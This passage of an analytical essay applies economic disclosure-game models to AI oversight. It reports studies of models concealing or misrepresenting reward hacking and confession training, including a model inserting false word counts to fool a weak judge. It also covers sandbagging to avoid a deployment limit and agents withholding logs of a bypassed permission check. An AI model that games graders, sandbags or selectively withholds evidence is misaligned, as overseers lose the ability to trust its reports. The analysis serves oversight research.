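With q = 0.25 and c = 0.1, P is about 0.34 and t is about 0.44. Compared with doubt alone, the cost raises the threshold by 0.11, which silences many more agents, but it raises P by less than 0.01, which adds very little to the profit from silence. Most of the newly silent agents have qualities between 0.33 and 0.44, too close to the previous average for silent agents to change it much.

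### When a cost does not stop unraveling

Bertomeu and colleagues show that a disclosure cost doesn't always lead to withholding, contrary to the common view. A full-disclosure equilibrium exists if no sender's cost exceeds the difference between that sender's value and the worst possible value. A cost that rises with quality can meet this condition, but a fixed cost of 0.1 doesn't in the running example, because an agent with x = 0.05 would end up below zero by disclosing.

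The average cost is 0.1 in each row of this table, but the share of silent agents varies.

| Who pays more | Cost at quality x | Agents that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with better work | 0.2x | none |
| All pay the same | 0.1 | 20% |
| Agents with worse work | 0.2(1 − x) | 29% |

In the first row, an agent that discloses keeps 0.8x. If the overseer rated silence at some P above zero, agents below 1.25P would stay silent, but their average quality would be only 0.625P. The rating therefore falls to zero and everyone discloses, although the best agents lose twice as much as they would under the fixed cost. According to Smith, a common criticism of the original models is that the cost should depend on the firm's value. The table shows that whether anyone withholds can depend on whether the cost rises or falls with value.

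Unraveling can survive a fixed cost if very bad outcomes are common enough. For a threshold to hold, the sender at the threshold must be better than the average silent sender by c. In the running example this gap is t/2, so for any small cost there is a low threshold where the gap equals the cost. Bertomeu and colleagues give the example of a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a normal distribution. The senders below any threshold then average at least 1 less than the threshold. If the cost is below 1 (about 70% of the standard deviation), the sender at any proposed threshold would rather disclose than be rated with the senders below it, so no threshold holds.

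Publicly wasting money could let senders reveal everything even when some cannot afford proof. With a fixed cost of 0.1, an agent with x = 0.04 could spend 0.04 on something useless. The overseer would infer its quality from the amount, and the agent would be left with nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that senders would do this, since silence can leave them better off, and they favour the equilibrium with the highest P when several exist. Senders who would gain from a more favourable interpretation of silence could propose it, and the receiver would find that it described exactly those senders.

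### Private costs and bad news

When costs differ between senders, some disclose facts that others would hide. Suppose disclosure is free for half the agents in the running example and costs the other half 0.3. P is then about 0.21. Agents with no cost disclose anything above 0.21, including much below-average work, while the others disclose only above 0.51. About 36% of agents stay silent, compared with 30% if all agents had the average cost of 0.15.

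No agent in this example discloses a quality below P. An agent would do so only if the cost were negative, meaning that the agent benefits from disclosure itself, as does a manager who fears a lawsuit for hiding bad news. If silence exposed an agent to an expected loss of 0.1, the agent would disclose any x above P − 0.1.

Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of firms, with and without earnings forecasts. They could not see what silent managers expected, so they inferred it from the earnings their firms later reported. In standard deviations of actual earnings, the estimated average disclosure cost was 1.77 and the standard deviation of costs was 4.04, while managers' expectations varied by only 0.65.

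Firms whose earnings turn out as analysts expected issue a forecast about a third of the time. If every firm faced the average cost, only about 3 in 1,000 would issue one. The estimates imply that managers disclose 40% of the time when their expectations are one standard deviation above average, and 28% when they are one standard deviation below. Good news makes disclosure more likely, but differences in cost matter much more. The estimates also imply that about a third of observations have a negative cost, which accounts for the many forecasts of bad news.

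These costs are inferred from the pattern of forecasts, not measured directly, and may reflect managers' ignorance, habit or fear of being sued. The method assumes that costs are normally distributed and independent of the news. If costs and news are correlated, the same data fit a range of average costs, and with a strong positive correlation the average could be negative.

### What could act as a cost for an AI system

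Training can create a disclosure cost for an AI system, even though the system has no competitors. Suppose a model passes a programming test by using a shortcut and discloses it. If the grader lowers the score to what the work deserves, the model loses only the inflated estimate, as any sender with bad news does. If the grader also deducts points for the admission, or gives higher marks to shorter, more confident reports, the extra loss is a disclosure cost.

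The cost of disclosure is infinite when the reply format has no room for a caveat, as in Guo and colleagues' tests. Under a word limit, the sender can include a caveat, but it takes the place of something else that might earn reward, so the cost is finite.

Disclosing a problem can also interrupt the task. An agent that reports an obstacle may have to wait for instructions or give up the task, and so lose any reward for finishing. Serious problems are the most likely to stop the work, so this cost is highest for the worst facts. In the table above, that pattern of costs leads to the most withholding.

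There is some evidence that agents avoid admitting shortcuts they have noticed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. Two automated judges agreed that 681 runs involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task intended. A language model then read what the agents had written. In about 17% of these runs, the agent questioned whether the method was valid. In 42.7%, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy, without saying what was wrong with it. These agents may have feared losing reward, or they may have believed the shortcut was legitimate.

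Some training methods deliberately penalize a model for reporting its own shortcuts, which gives it a reason to stop reporting them as well as a reason to stop taking them. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compares a penalty based on the model's self-report with its own method for detecting reward hacking. On coding tasks, the self-report penalty raised the share of attempts that solved the problem honestly from 3–6% without a penalty to about 17%, and late in training models cheated in only 0.8% of attempts. However, even honest solutions lost reward, because they received an average self-report score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 under the paper's own method.

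### Rewarding the report separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the penalty for admitting misbehavior. After a model answers, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession, which must list the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assess whether it met each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it.

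This changes the model's incentives as well as the disclosure cost. Only accuracy and completeness earn reward in a confession, so the model, unlike the agent in the running example, gains nothing there from a high estimate of its work. If the scoring works, the model has no reason to withhold a bad fact.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that even with imperfect scoring, honesty is the better strategy as long as the judge is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. They expect this condition to usually hold, because a model that cheated can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for unknown ones.

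OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put a false word count, such as "(12)", after its sentences, so the judge caught fewer of its failures as training went on. But training with the same judge made the confessions more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

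### What the reported rates measure

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehavior. Averaged over the tests, the model disobeyed instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The model would therefore have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehavior if it misbehaved in half of the runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

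*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives enough detail to calculate a more useful rate, the share of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) that the model admitted. Across five tests, the model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of runs, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. The published shares add up to only 95.3%, and if all the missing runs were unadmitted hallucinations, the rate would be 84%. In another 11% of runs, the model confessed to hallucinations that had not happened, so more than a fifth of its confessions were false.

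According to the same summary, the model admitted at least half of its misbehavior in 11 of 12 evaluations and less than half in the other. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports an admission rate of nearly 90% in some tests of hacking, counting only runs in which the model broke the rules.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. They counted a confession as good if it named a goal the model had failed to meet and said that the bad behavior was the reason. When the model had misbehaved, training made good confessions more common on most tests, but less common on a test of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. In that test, the model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the inadequate confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but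 did not say it did so to stay below the limit.

A model can truthfully admit that it gave a wrong answer but leave out why, which is what an overseer most needs to know. The answer might be an ordinary mistake, but if the model gave it to avoid a consequence, that suggests its other test scores are also unreliable. The omission need not be deliberate, since a model may not know why it gave an answer.

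OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to confusion, such as unclear instructions or a mistake the model did not notice. This suggests that the model rarely hid anything it knew about, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the training would stop a model that did. The researchers also found no deliberate omissions by the model before confession training. Much of the improvement may therefore come from more thorough reports.

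### Omissions that the judge cannot detect

Critics have objected that the method can still reward a model for hiding a fault that the judge would not find. Suppose a judge notices an unreported shortcut 1% of the time, but misunderstands an honest account of it and marks it as inaccurate 4% of the time. If an accepted confession earns a reward of 1, leaving the shortcut out earns 0.99 on average and admitting it earns 0.96. The design has removed the original disincentive to admit the shortcut, but the risk of a misunderstanding creates a new one. A model could also make its confession look thorough by listing several minor faults.

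A heavy penalty for omissions would help if the judge sometimes finds them. In this example, the model does better by admitting a fault if the penalty for a detected omission is more than three times the reward for an accepted confession. OpenAI's researchers have said they use such penalties and are looking into giving the judge more computing power than the model. Neither measure works for a fault that no judge would ever recognise. In the word-counting experiment, by contrast, the judge could easily confirm a fault once the model had pointed it out.

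Later results on separate channels for honest reports are mixed. In a small reproduction of OpenAI's experiment, a model of about 8 billion parameters kept cheating while its confessions became more honest. The confessions stayed honest when instructions pushed the model towards dishonesty, except when the prompt was an explicit jailbreak. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to use an output channel rewarded only for honesty. The models still told some of the same lies there as in their ordinary answers, and the method worked no better than general honesty training. That experiment tested lies, so it is only indirect evidence about omissions.

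The way developers use confessions could also restore the penalty for disclosing. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behavior. A developer that finds a fault through a confession has good reason to correct it. But if admissions regularly lead to training against the admitted behavior, the process will favor models that hide their faults as well as models that have none. OpenAI's separation of the two rewards does not prevent this, because it only governs how a given answer and its confession are scored.

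Even when confessing has no downside for a model, it may answer every question honestly and still leave out something important that nobody thought to ask about, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. A confession follows a fixed structure built around the task's goals, whereas a chain of thought may mention an unexpected problem in passing. In their tests, monitoring software was in many cases worse at detecting influences such as hints when it was given confessions instead of the chain of thought, though in some cases it was better.

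## Facts that cannot be ranked from worst to best

The agents so far have all wanted the overseer's estimate to be as high as possible. The lowest quality was therefore the worst news for every agent, and the overseer knew what to suspect when a result was missing. Other facts have no such order. A program can run faster but use more memory, and a system can lose users by looking too weak or lose permissions by looking too powerful. A receiver that wants to be skeptical about silence then has to work out which fact would be the worst, and there may not be one.

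### What makes a fact the worst

A skeptical receiver deters silence by treating every silent sender as one particular type. This works only if no silent sender would gain from being taken for that type. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, formalized this as a relation between types. Write v(s|t) for what a sender of type t gets when the receiver believes it is type s. Type t wants to pass for type s if v(s|t) > v(t|t), meaning that it gets more when the receiver mistakes it for s than when the receiver knows its true type. The worst-case type for a message is a type that could have sent it and that none of the other possible senders wants to pass for. In the running example, the worst-case type is x = 0 for silence and x = 0.3 for the message "x is at least 0.3".

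Suppose the receiver attributes any unexpected message to a single type. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that full disclosure is then an equilibrium if and only if every message has a worst-case type and every type can send a message for which it is the worst-case type. An agent with x = 0.7 can meet the second condition by proving only that x is at least 0.7, because the agents that want to pass for it are all below 0.7 and cannot send that message. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, gives the practical example of a seller who asks a buyer to post a bond equal to his reported budget, which keeps buyers from claiming a larger budget than they have.

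Earlier papers gave simpler conditions under which the worst-case type is easy to find. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, studied parties that can make provable statements before they play a game. As Mathis summarises their result, every equilibrium reveals all private information if each party can prove that its information is at least as high as it really is, and always gains when the others believe it is higher. Competing firms with private production costs fit this condition if lower costs count as higher information. Each firm wants its rivals to think its costs are low, so the rivals can assume that a silent firm has the highest possible costs.

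*Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages* (Seidmann and Winter, 1997) allows the sender's ideal action to depend on what the sender knows. For example, an adviser might always want the client to spend 10% more than the client would if fully informed. An adviser who knows that the right budget is 100 wants the client to believe it is 110, but not 200. The adviser never wants the client to believe the right budget is lower than it is, so the client can still respond to silence by assuming the lowest possible figure.

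The worst-case type can also be in the middle. In an example from Mathis, a doctor diagnoses a patient, who then decides how much surgery to authorise. Both want more surgery for a worse condition, but the doctor wants less than the patient does in mild cases and more in severe ones. The doctor would therefore like a mild case to seem milder and a severe case to seem more severe. Between them is a condition for which both want the same amount of surgery. A doctor who has seen any other condition would not want it mistaken for this one, so the patient can assume this one when the doctor says nothing.

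If the doctor instead pulls every case towards the middle, the outcome depends on how strong the pull is. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, the patient authorises surgery in proportion to it, and the doctor's loss grows with the square of the distance from the doctor's ideal amount. If the doctor would move each case part or all of the way to 0.5, each doctor only wants to pass for one with a less extreme case, so the patient can respond to silence by assuming the most extreme case. If the doctor would move each case past 0.5, a doctor who sees 0.2 wants to pass for one who sees 0.8, and vice versa, so the patient has no worst case to assume. Hagenbach and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for facts with any number of dimensions.

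### Three types in a circle

If silence has no worst-case type, then for each type there is another that wants to pass for it. We can start with any type, move to one that wants to pass for it, then to one that wants to pass for that one, and so on. If the number of types is finite, we must eventually return to a type we have already visited, which makes a cycle. Hagenbach and colleagues show that every finite set of types has a worst-case type exactly when there are no cycles.

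Suppose a firm assigns a new employee to the department that matches her training, which is equally likely to be accounting, sales or design. She can prove her training or say nothing. Accountants would rather work in sales, salespeople in design, and designers in accounting. If the firm treats silent employees as accountants, designers will stay silent. If it treats them as salespeople, accountants will stay silent, and if it treats them as designers, salespeople will.

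Because of the cycle, the firm cannot deter silence by assuming one particular type. Full disclosure is still possible, because the firm may respond to silence by considering all three backgrounds equally likely and assigning the employee at random. If an employee gets 0 in the department that matches her training, 1 in the one she wants and −2 in the remaining one, a silent employee gets −1/3 on average, so all three types do better by proving their training.

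If the employee instead gets 2 in the department she wants and −1 in the remaining one, no response by the firm deters every employee from staying silent. Suppose the firm sends silent employees to accounting, sales and design with probabilities a, s and d. Accountants disclose only if 2s ≤ d, salespeople only if 2d ≤ a, and designers only if 2a ≤ s. Adding the three conditions gives 2 ≤ 1, because the probabilities sum to 1. Full disclosure is therefore not an equilibrium, since at least one type gains by hiding her training. Silence by everyone is an equilibrium, since random assignment now gives each employee 1/3 on average. With other numbers, full disclosure is still an equilibrium as long as the loss in the unwanted department is at least as large as the gain in the wanted one.

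The receiver may also have a safe option that every sender dislikes. Hagenbach and colleagues describe a receiver who does not know which of two policies the sender favours, and who deters silence by threatening to keep the status quo. The threat works only if the receiver would rather keep the status quo than choose a policy blindly, and if the sender prefers both policies to the status quo.

A cycle also can prevent full disclosure only if all the types in it can send the same message. In another of their examples, full disclosure is an equilibrium until the sender gets one more message, which three of the four types can send and which has no worst-case type. So giving a sender more ways to present evidence can make full disclosure harder to support. This cannot happen without cycles, because any new message then has a worst-case type.

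A cycle can arise only if the sender's preferences over the receiver's beliefs depend on what the sender knows. If every type of sender gets the same payoff from a given belief, the payoffs rank the beliefs. Then if passing for B is better than passing for A, and passing for C is better than passing for B, passing for A cannot be better than passing for C. So when the sender cares only about what the receiver believes, there is always a worst fact for the receiver to assume, even if the sender doesn't want the highest possible estimate.

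### A preference for a middle estimate

Suppose the agent in the running example gets 1 if the overseer's estimate is between 0.4 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise. It might be a system that benefits from looking useful but not dangerous, where x now measures its capability. Under full disclosure, only the 30% of agents whose x is in that range get 1.

Let the agents inside the band prove x and the others stay silent. The overall average is 0.5 and the average inside the band is 0.55, so the estimate after silence is

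P = (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.55) / 0.7 ≈ 0.48.

This value lies inside the band, so every agent succeeds. Agents below 0.4 succeed because agents above 0.7 are also silent, and vice versa. If the agents inside the band stay silent too, P is 0.5 and everyone still succeeds.

The estimate is correct on average, but in the first version no silent agent has x in the band. About 57% have x below 0.4, and the other 43% have x above 0.7. An overseer that considered this distribution would not mistake a silent agent for a moderate one. If its decision depended on the probability that x lies in the band, agents inside the band would prove that they were inside, and silence would show that an agent was outside. Agents gain from silence here because the overseer acts on an average of two opposite risks.

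When the band is further from the average, the agent needs a vague report instead of silence. If the agent needs an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8, silence fails because it produces an estimate of at most 0.5. The report "x is at least 0.2", which won approval in the earlier yes-or-no example, produces an estimate of 0.6 here too, so 80% of agents succeed, compared with 20% under full disclosure.

With the original band, full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because the overseer can treat every silent agent as if x were 0.1. Agents inside the band then have to disclose, and the others get nothing whether they disclose or not. In the classical case, a slightly better agent always has a reason to leave the silent group, but here an agent at 0.9 does equally well by disclosing or staying silent.

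This indifference makes full disclosure fragile. Suppose agents can only prove x or stay silent, and proving x reduces their payoff, however slightly. Agents outside the band then stay silent regardless of how the overseer interprets silence. Their average is 0.48, so an overseer that reasons correctly rates them inside the band, and agents inside the band also stay silent to avoid the reduction. The only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to stay silent. A small bonus for disclosure gives agents outside the band a reason to disclose if silent agents are rated outside it, but doesn't remove the equilibrium in which silent agents are rated inside it, because disclosing there would mean giving up 1 for the bonus.

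*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) proposes a general test for choosing between such equilibria. An equilibrium fails if a group of types could announce a joint change of behaviour that only they are able and willing to join, and all of them would gain once the receiver correctly understood who had joined. In the running example, shared silence passes the test but full disclosure fails, because agents outside the band could announce that they will all stay silent. An overseer that believed them would set its estimate at 0.48, and they would all gain. Agents inside the band already succeed, so they gain nothing by joining, and it would make no difference if they did.

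The paper's own example has the same structure. A centrist politician in office knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better, and the two are equally likely. The voter gets 1 from the challenger who suits her better, 0 from the other and 0.9 from re-electing the incumbent. The incumbent loses office if he proves either fact. If he says nothing and the voter still thinks the two facts equally likely, either challenger gives her only 0.5 on average, so she re-elects him. For the voter to learn the truth in equilibrium, she has to treat silence as at least 90% likely to mean one particular fact, even though a politician hiding the other fact would have the same reason to be silent.

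According to Gieczewski and Titova, most earlier work instead selects the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. In the evidence games of Hart and colleagues, where the sender always wants a higher reward, the outcomes selected this way also pass the coalition test. When the sender prefers a middle estimate, the test favors an outcome that is worse for the receiver. The test is most convincing when senders can explain their silence to a receiver who has no fixed policy. A receiver that has publicly committed to treating silence as bad has less reason to accept the explanation, although it would then misjudge anyone who stayed silent anyway.

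### Facts with several dimensions

A fact can have a worst case however many measurements it takes to describe it, as long as the sender's wishes do not form a cycle. Hagenbach and colleagues consider a sender who wants to seem close to one of several social norms and also wants the receiver to choose an action close to the truth. The receiver can assume the worst case, which is that the sender is as far from all the norms as the evidence allows.

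Buyers often agree on how to rank one attribute of a product but disagree on another. Suppose a seller's wine is good or poor, and sweet or dry, with all four combinations equally likely. Half the buyers prefer sweet wine and half prefer dry. A buyer values a good wine at 10 in her preferred style and 4 in the other, and a poor wine at 8 and 2. The seller can prove the quality, the style, both or neither, and then sets the price. The table shows the seller's highest income per potential buyer.

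| What buyers know | Good wine | Poor wine |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and style | 5 | 4 |
| Quality only | 7 | 5 |
| Neither | 6 | 6 |

A seller who shows that a good wine is sweet can charge 10, but only half the buyers will pay. If buyers know only that the wine is good, each expects it to be worth 7 to her, so the seller can charge everyone 7. Sellers of good wine therefore prove the quality and hide the style. Buyers infer that a wine without proof of quality is poor, so they learn every wine's quality but not its style. Hiding the style earns sellers 2 more on a good wine and 1 more on a poor one, but half the buyers end up with a wine worth less to them than they paid.

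Buyers could get sellers to disclose the style by assuming that every unlabelled wine is sweet, because sellers would then earn no more by hiding the style than by showing it. But buyers could just as reasonably assume that the wine is dry, and sellers of both styles have the same reason not to disclose it, as in the politician's case.

In a similar example, Gieczewski and Titova show that hiding everything can be best for senders on average and still fail their test. The sender's quality is high or low, and revealing anything about a second, irrelevant attribute hurts the sender. If all types hide everything, each gets about 0.71. If they reveal only quality, high types get 1 and low types get 0, an average of 0.5. High types still prefer to break away, since they can prove their quality without revealing the other attribute. Gieczewski and Titova therefore predict that senders reveal quality,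 as they would if the second attribute did not exist, and hide the second attribute.

This separation is possible only if the seller can prove quality without revealing style. Suppose the only proof of the wine's quality, which all buyers rank the same way, is a laboratory report that also gives its style, about which they disagree. The seller of a good wine then gets 5 with the report and 6 without it. Sellers of good wine therefore withhold the report, and buyers learn neither the quality nor the style.

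*Selling with evidence* (Koessler and Skreta, 2019) studies a seller who knows the product's characteristics, can choose to certify them, and can design the whole selling procedure instead of just setting one price. If the seller can certify a rich enough set of statements, some equilibrium procedure earns as much on average as the best one the seller could have chosen before learning the characteristics, so knowing them in advance need not reduce average profit.

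### How much can stay hidden

When a receiver has only a few possible actions, a sender may be able to profit from concealment even if everyone agrees on the ranking of facts. Titova and Zhang show that the sender must get at least its full-disclosure payoff in equilibrium, since it can always prove the truth. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, any assignment of types to actions is an equilibrium outcome as long as it gives each type at least that payoff and the receiver is willing to take each action given the types assigned to it. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) work out how much a sender can gain this way in *Withholding Verifiable Information*. In their example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer wants the product if she expects a quality of at least 0.5, and an add-on as well if she expects at least 0.75. The seller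 earns 0.5 from the product alone and 1 from both.

| Quality | Purchase if the buyer knows the quality | Purchase in the seller's best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | nothing | nothing |
| 0.25 to 0.31 | nothing | product and add-on |
| 0.31 to 0.5 | nothing | product |
| 0.5 to 0.69 | product | product |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | product | product and add-on |
| 0.75 to 1 | product and add-on | product and add-on |

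The seller groups some fairly poor products with the best ones so that the group's average quality is exactly 0.75, and the middling products average exactly 0.5. Average profit rises from 0.375 to about 0.56, the most the seller could get by committing in advance to a rule for releasing information. If the product alone earns 0.6, the best such rule would put some products above 0.75 in the middle group, but their sellers would rather prove the quality and sell the add-on. The best equilibrium then earns 0.609, compared with 0.613 under commitment. In both cases, Shishkin and colleagues find that full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and that every profit level between full disclosure and the best equilibrium can be reached in some equilibrium. If the buyer could instead purchase any fraction of a unit, as in Milgrom's model, withholding would unravel into full disclosure.

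A worst-case type can support concealment as well as disclosure. Ali and colleagues show that senders who never gain from full disclosure can reach almost any outcome of an information rule, but their result requires a worst-case type. The receiver discourages every unexpected message by assuming the worst, even when the message would reveal more than the equilibrium does. Without a worst-case type, some outcomes cannot be reached. In their example, the receiver wants action 1 for types below one half and action 2 for types above it. Action 2 gives every sender 0.5, while action 1 gives 1 to the upper types and 0 to the lower ones, so each group wants to pass for the other. If the receiver answers silence with action 1 at least half the time, the upper types gain by staying silent, and otherwise the lower types do, so no equilibrium comes close to full disclosure, whatever the receiver believes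 about silence.

### AI reports with this shape

A developer may replace an AI system that looks weak and restrict one that looks dangerous, so the system may do best if the developer thinks its abilities are middling. The sandbagging test that Barak and colleagues used gave the model a reason to look less able, because it faced not being deployed if it scored above 50%, but no reason to avoid looking too weak.

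The same problem can arise when an assistant reports on a borderline request. If the overseer sees only that the assistant answered, it will expect an average amount of detail. That estimate may suit both an assistant that gave too little detail to be useful and one that gave enough to be dangerous. The overseer would do better to estimate how likely the answer was to be dangerous than how detailed it was, just as the 43% of silent agents above 0.7 matter more than an average of 0.48.

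Unlike sweet and dry wine, helpfulness and risk each have a clear worst end, so an overseer that can get separate evidence on each can be skeptical about both. This is harder when the same evidence covers both. Suppose an agent finishes a task by working around a broken permission check. The log proves its skill but also shows that it ignored a limit, so the agent may withhold the log to hide the violation, even though this hides its skill too. A choice between speed and memory is closer to the wine example. If users differ in what they need, an agent that doesn't say which one it favored can leave every user expecting an acceptable result, and the overseer has no obvious worst case to assume.

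Cycles are less likely to be a problem when training rewards a system only according to the grader's judgment. The reward for a given judgment then doesn't depend on the truth, so the grader could always respond to silence with the judgment that is worst for the system. A system with its own preferences about which tasks it receives could be different, as the employees are.

Unlike the overseer in an equilibrium, a grader in training can also follow a fixed rule that is wrong about the agents that stay silent. For example, it could rate every missing capability result as a failure. But if agents prefer a middle estimate, this rule alone would not teach those outside the band to disclose, because they would score nothing either way, and any disadvantage to reporting would push them towards silence. Adding a small bonus for disclosure would give every agent that has a result a reason to report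 it. The combined rule would also mark down agents that have no result, unless they could prove that they have none.

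## Not knowing which way the sender is biased

An AI agent may withhold its score on a programming test because the score is low and it wants more work, or because the score is high and it wants to avoid restrictions. If the overseer knew which of these the agent wanted, it could assume the worst about the missing score. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether the worst is a low score or a high one. The agent that wanted a middle estimate also had facts to hide at both ends, but the overseer knew what that agent wanted.

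### Two motives for the same silence

The quality of an agent's work, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the average is 0. Every agent knows its x and can prove it for free, and the overseer knows this. Whatever their x, a share h of agents (high-seekers) want the highest possible estimate, and the rest (low-seekers) want the lowest.

Suppose the overseer treats silence as −1, as it would in the classical case. High-seekers then disclose, but every low-seeker stays silent to get the lowest possible estimate. That estimate is wrong, because the silent agents' average x is 0. If the overseer instead treats silence as 1, every high-seeker stays silent to get the highest possible estimate. For any estimate in between, both a high-seeker with x = −1 and a low-seeker with x = 1 prefer silence. Full disclosure is therefore not an equilibrium as long as there are some agents of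 each kind.

In equilibrium, high-seekers hide every x below P, the estimate after silence, and low-seekers hide every x above it. P is right on average when the total by which it overrates the first group equals the total by which it underrates the second, so

h(1 + P)² = (1 − h)(1 − P)².

Each h gives a single P, and the share of all facts that stay hidden works out to √(h(1 − h)).

| Agents that want a high estimate (h) | Estimate after silence (P) | High-seekers that hide x | Low-seekers that hide x | All facts hidden |
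|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | −0.27 | 37% | 63% | 43% |
| 90% | −0.50 | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| 99% | −0.82 | 9% | 91% | 10% |
| 99.9% | −0.94 | 3% | 97% | 3% |
| 100% | −1 | none | (no such agents) | none |

Unraveling returns slowly as h approaches 100%. When low-seekers are rare, the figures are close to those in Dye's model, because low-seekers then hide almost every x, so their silence is about as uninformative as that of an agent with no evidence.

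In Dye's model, withholding harms the uninformed agents. In this model, the receiver underrates only agents that want a low estimate, so no agent loses and only the overseer is worse off. When h is 0.5, the average agent moves the estimate by 0.25 in the direction it wants. An agent that does not yet know its x can therefore expect to benefit from being able to withhold it, which was not true in Dye's model when the payoff was the estimate itself.

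Agents with the rarer motive gain more from withholding information. When 90% of agents are high-seekers, high-seekers gain 0.06 each on average and low-seekers gain 0.56, because the overseer's suspicion mostly lowers its estimate, as low-seekers want.

Gao (2024), in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, reaches the same general conclusion for a sender with one piece of verifiable evidence. If the receiver does not know whether the sender prefers a higher or lower action than the receiver does, fully informative communication is impossible, even when the receiver is certain that the sender is informed.

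### How much a small doubt matters

Agents in the example want an extreme estimate whatever the truth is. Mezzetti (2020), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, studied more moderate senders, who each want the estimate to differ from the truth by a fixed amount, called the sender's bias. The bias may be positive or negative, and only the sender knows what it is. The sender can report any range that contains the truth.

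A sender who knows that x is 0.4 and wants an estimate 0.1 too high can report that x is "between 0.4 and 0.6". So can a sender who knows that x is 0.6 and wants an estimate 0.1 too low. If only these two send that report and they are equally likely, the receiver estimates 0.5, which is what both want. Mezzetti shows that if x has no upper or lower limit and biases are spread evenly around zero, every sender has such a partner and can get their ideal estimate. If x has an upper limit, a sender at that limit who wants a higher estimate gains nothing by withholding information, because the receiver will never estimate above the limit.

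If the receiver knows the direction of the bias but not its size, it can again assume the worst, so the sender discloses everything. Mezzetti concludes that decision-makers do better with a strongly biased adviser whose direction is clear than with a mildly biased one whose direction is not, and that advisers should hide which way they are biased. He suggests, for example, that when Colin Powell presented evidence on Iraqi weapons to the United Nations in 2003, he had more power to persuade than Dick Cheney or Donald Rumsfeld because people saw him as a moderate.

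Slight doubt about the direction of the sender's bias does little harm in this model. The table uses Mezzetti's formulas for the version without limits and keeps the difference between the highest and lowest bias at 1.

| Biases spread evenly | Senders with a negative bias | Average error in the estimate | Most that any sender can raise the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
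| −0.1 to 0.9 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 0 to 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

When 10% of senders lean the other way, the average error is 0.01, compared with 0.11 in the two-direction example. Those 10% are only slightly biased, so they withhold little, and majority senders who withhold can rarely be mistaken for them. In the example, the minority wants the lowest estimate whatever the truth is, and a quarter of the majority can withhold by passing for the minority. In both models, any doubt about direction rules out full disclosure, but a small doubt leaves much hidden only if the rare senders lean strongly the other way. In the version Mezzetti published in 2025, which drops the even spread, the less common side does best, as in the example, and every sender on that side gets its ideal estimate.

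Moderate senders also hide different facts. Suppose an agent can only prove x or stay silent, the overseer assumes x is 0 if it stays silent, and the agent wants the estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. The agent hides x only when it is between −0.2 and 0. At x = −0.5 its ideal estimate is −0.4, so it would rather prove the truth than have the overseer assume 0. An agent with a bias of 0.3 hides everything between −0.6 and 0. Gao describes the same pattern for senders whose preferred estimate moves with the facts as closely as the receiver's does. The silence comes from the most biased senders, and the facts they hide are slightly unfavourable.

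### Evidence that the sender can only understate

Wolinsky's (2003) *Information transmission when the sender's preferences are uncertain* also has a receiver that does not know whether the sender wants a high or a low action, but the sender can prove only lower bounds on x. It can show as much or as little of its favourable evidence as it likes, so it may be able to prove that x is at least 0.3, but never that x is at most 0.3. Capability tests have this structure. A system that solves six problems out of ten proves it can solve those six, but its four failures do not prove that it could not have solved the others.

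In Mezzetti's summary of the result, senders that want a high action disclose fully above a threshold, and all others choose at random among lower reports. Lanzi and Mathis (2007), in *Consulting an Expert with Potentially Conflicting Preferences*, describe the outcome as a combination of two cases in which the receiver knows the sender's preference. A sender known to want a high action would reveal everything, and one known to want a low action would reveal nothing.

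In the two-direction example, this makes low-seekers equivalent to Dye's uninformed senders, because they all end up with the estimate after silence, P, whatever their x. If they make up 10% of agents, P is about −0.52 and 24% of high-seekers hide their results, almost the same as before. But low-seekers with x below −0.52 are now worse off, because they would like to prove how poor their work is and no evidence allows them to.

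One-sided evidence also limits how much the receiver gains from learning the direction of the sender's bias. If the overseer knew that every agent was a low-seeker, it still could not respond to silence with an estimate of 1, because an agent with x = −1 could not correct that estimate. All agents would stay silent, and the correct estimate would be 0.

### Managers' aims and investors' readings

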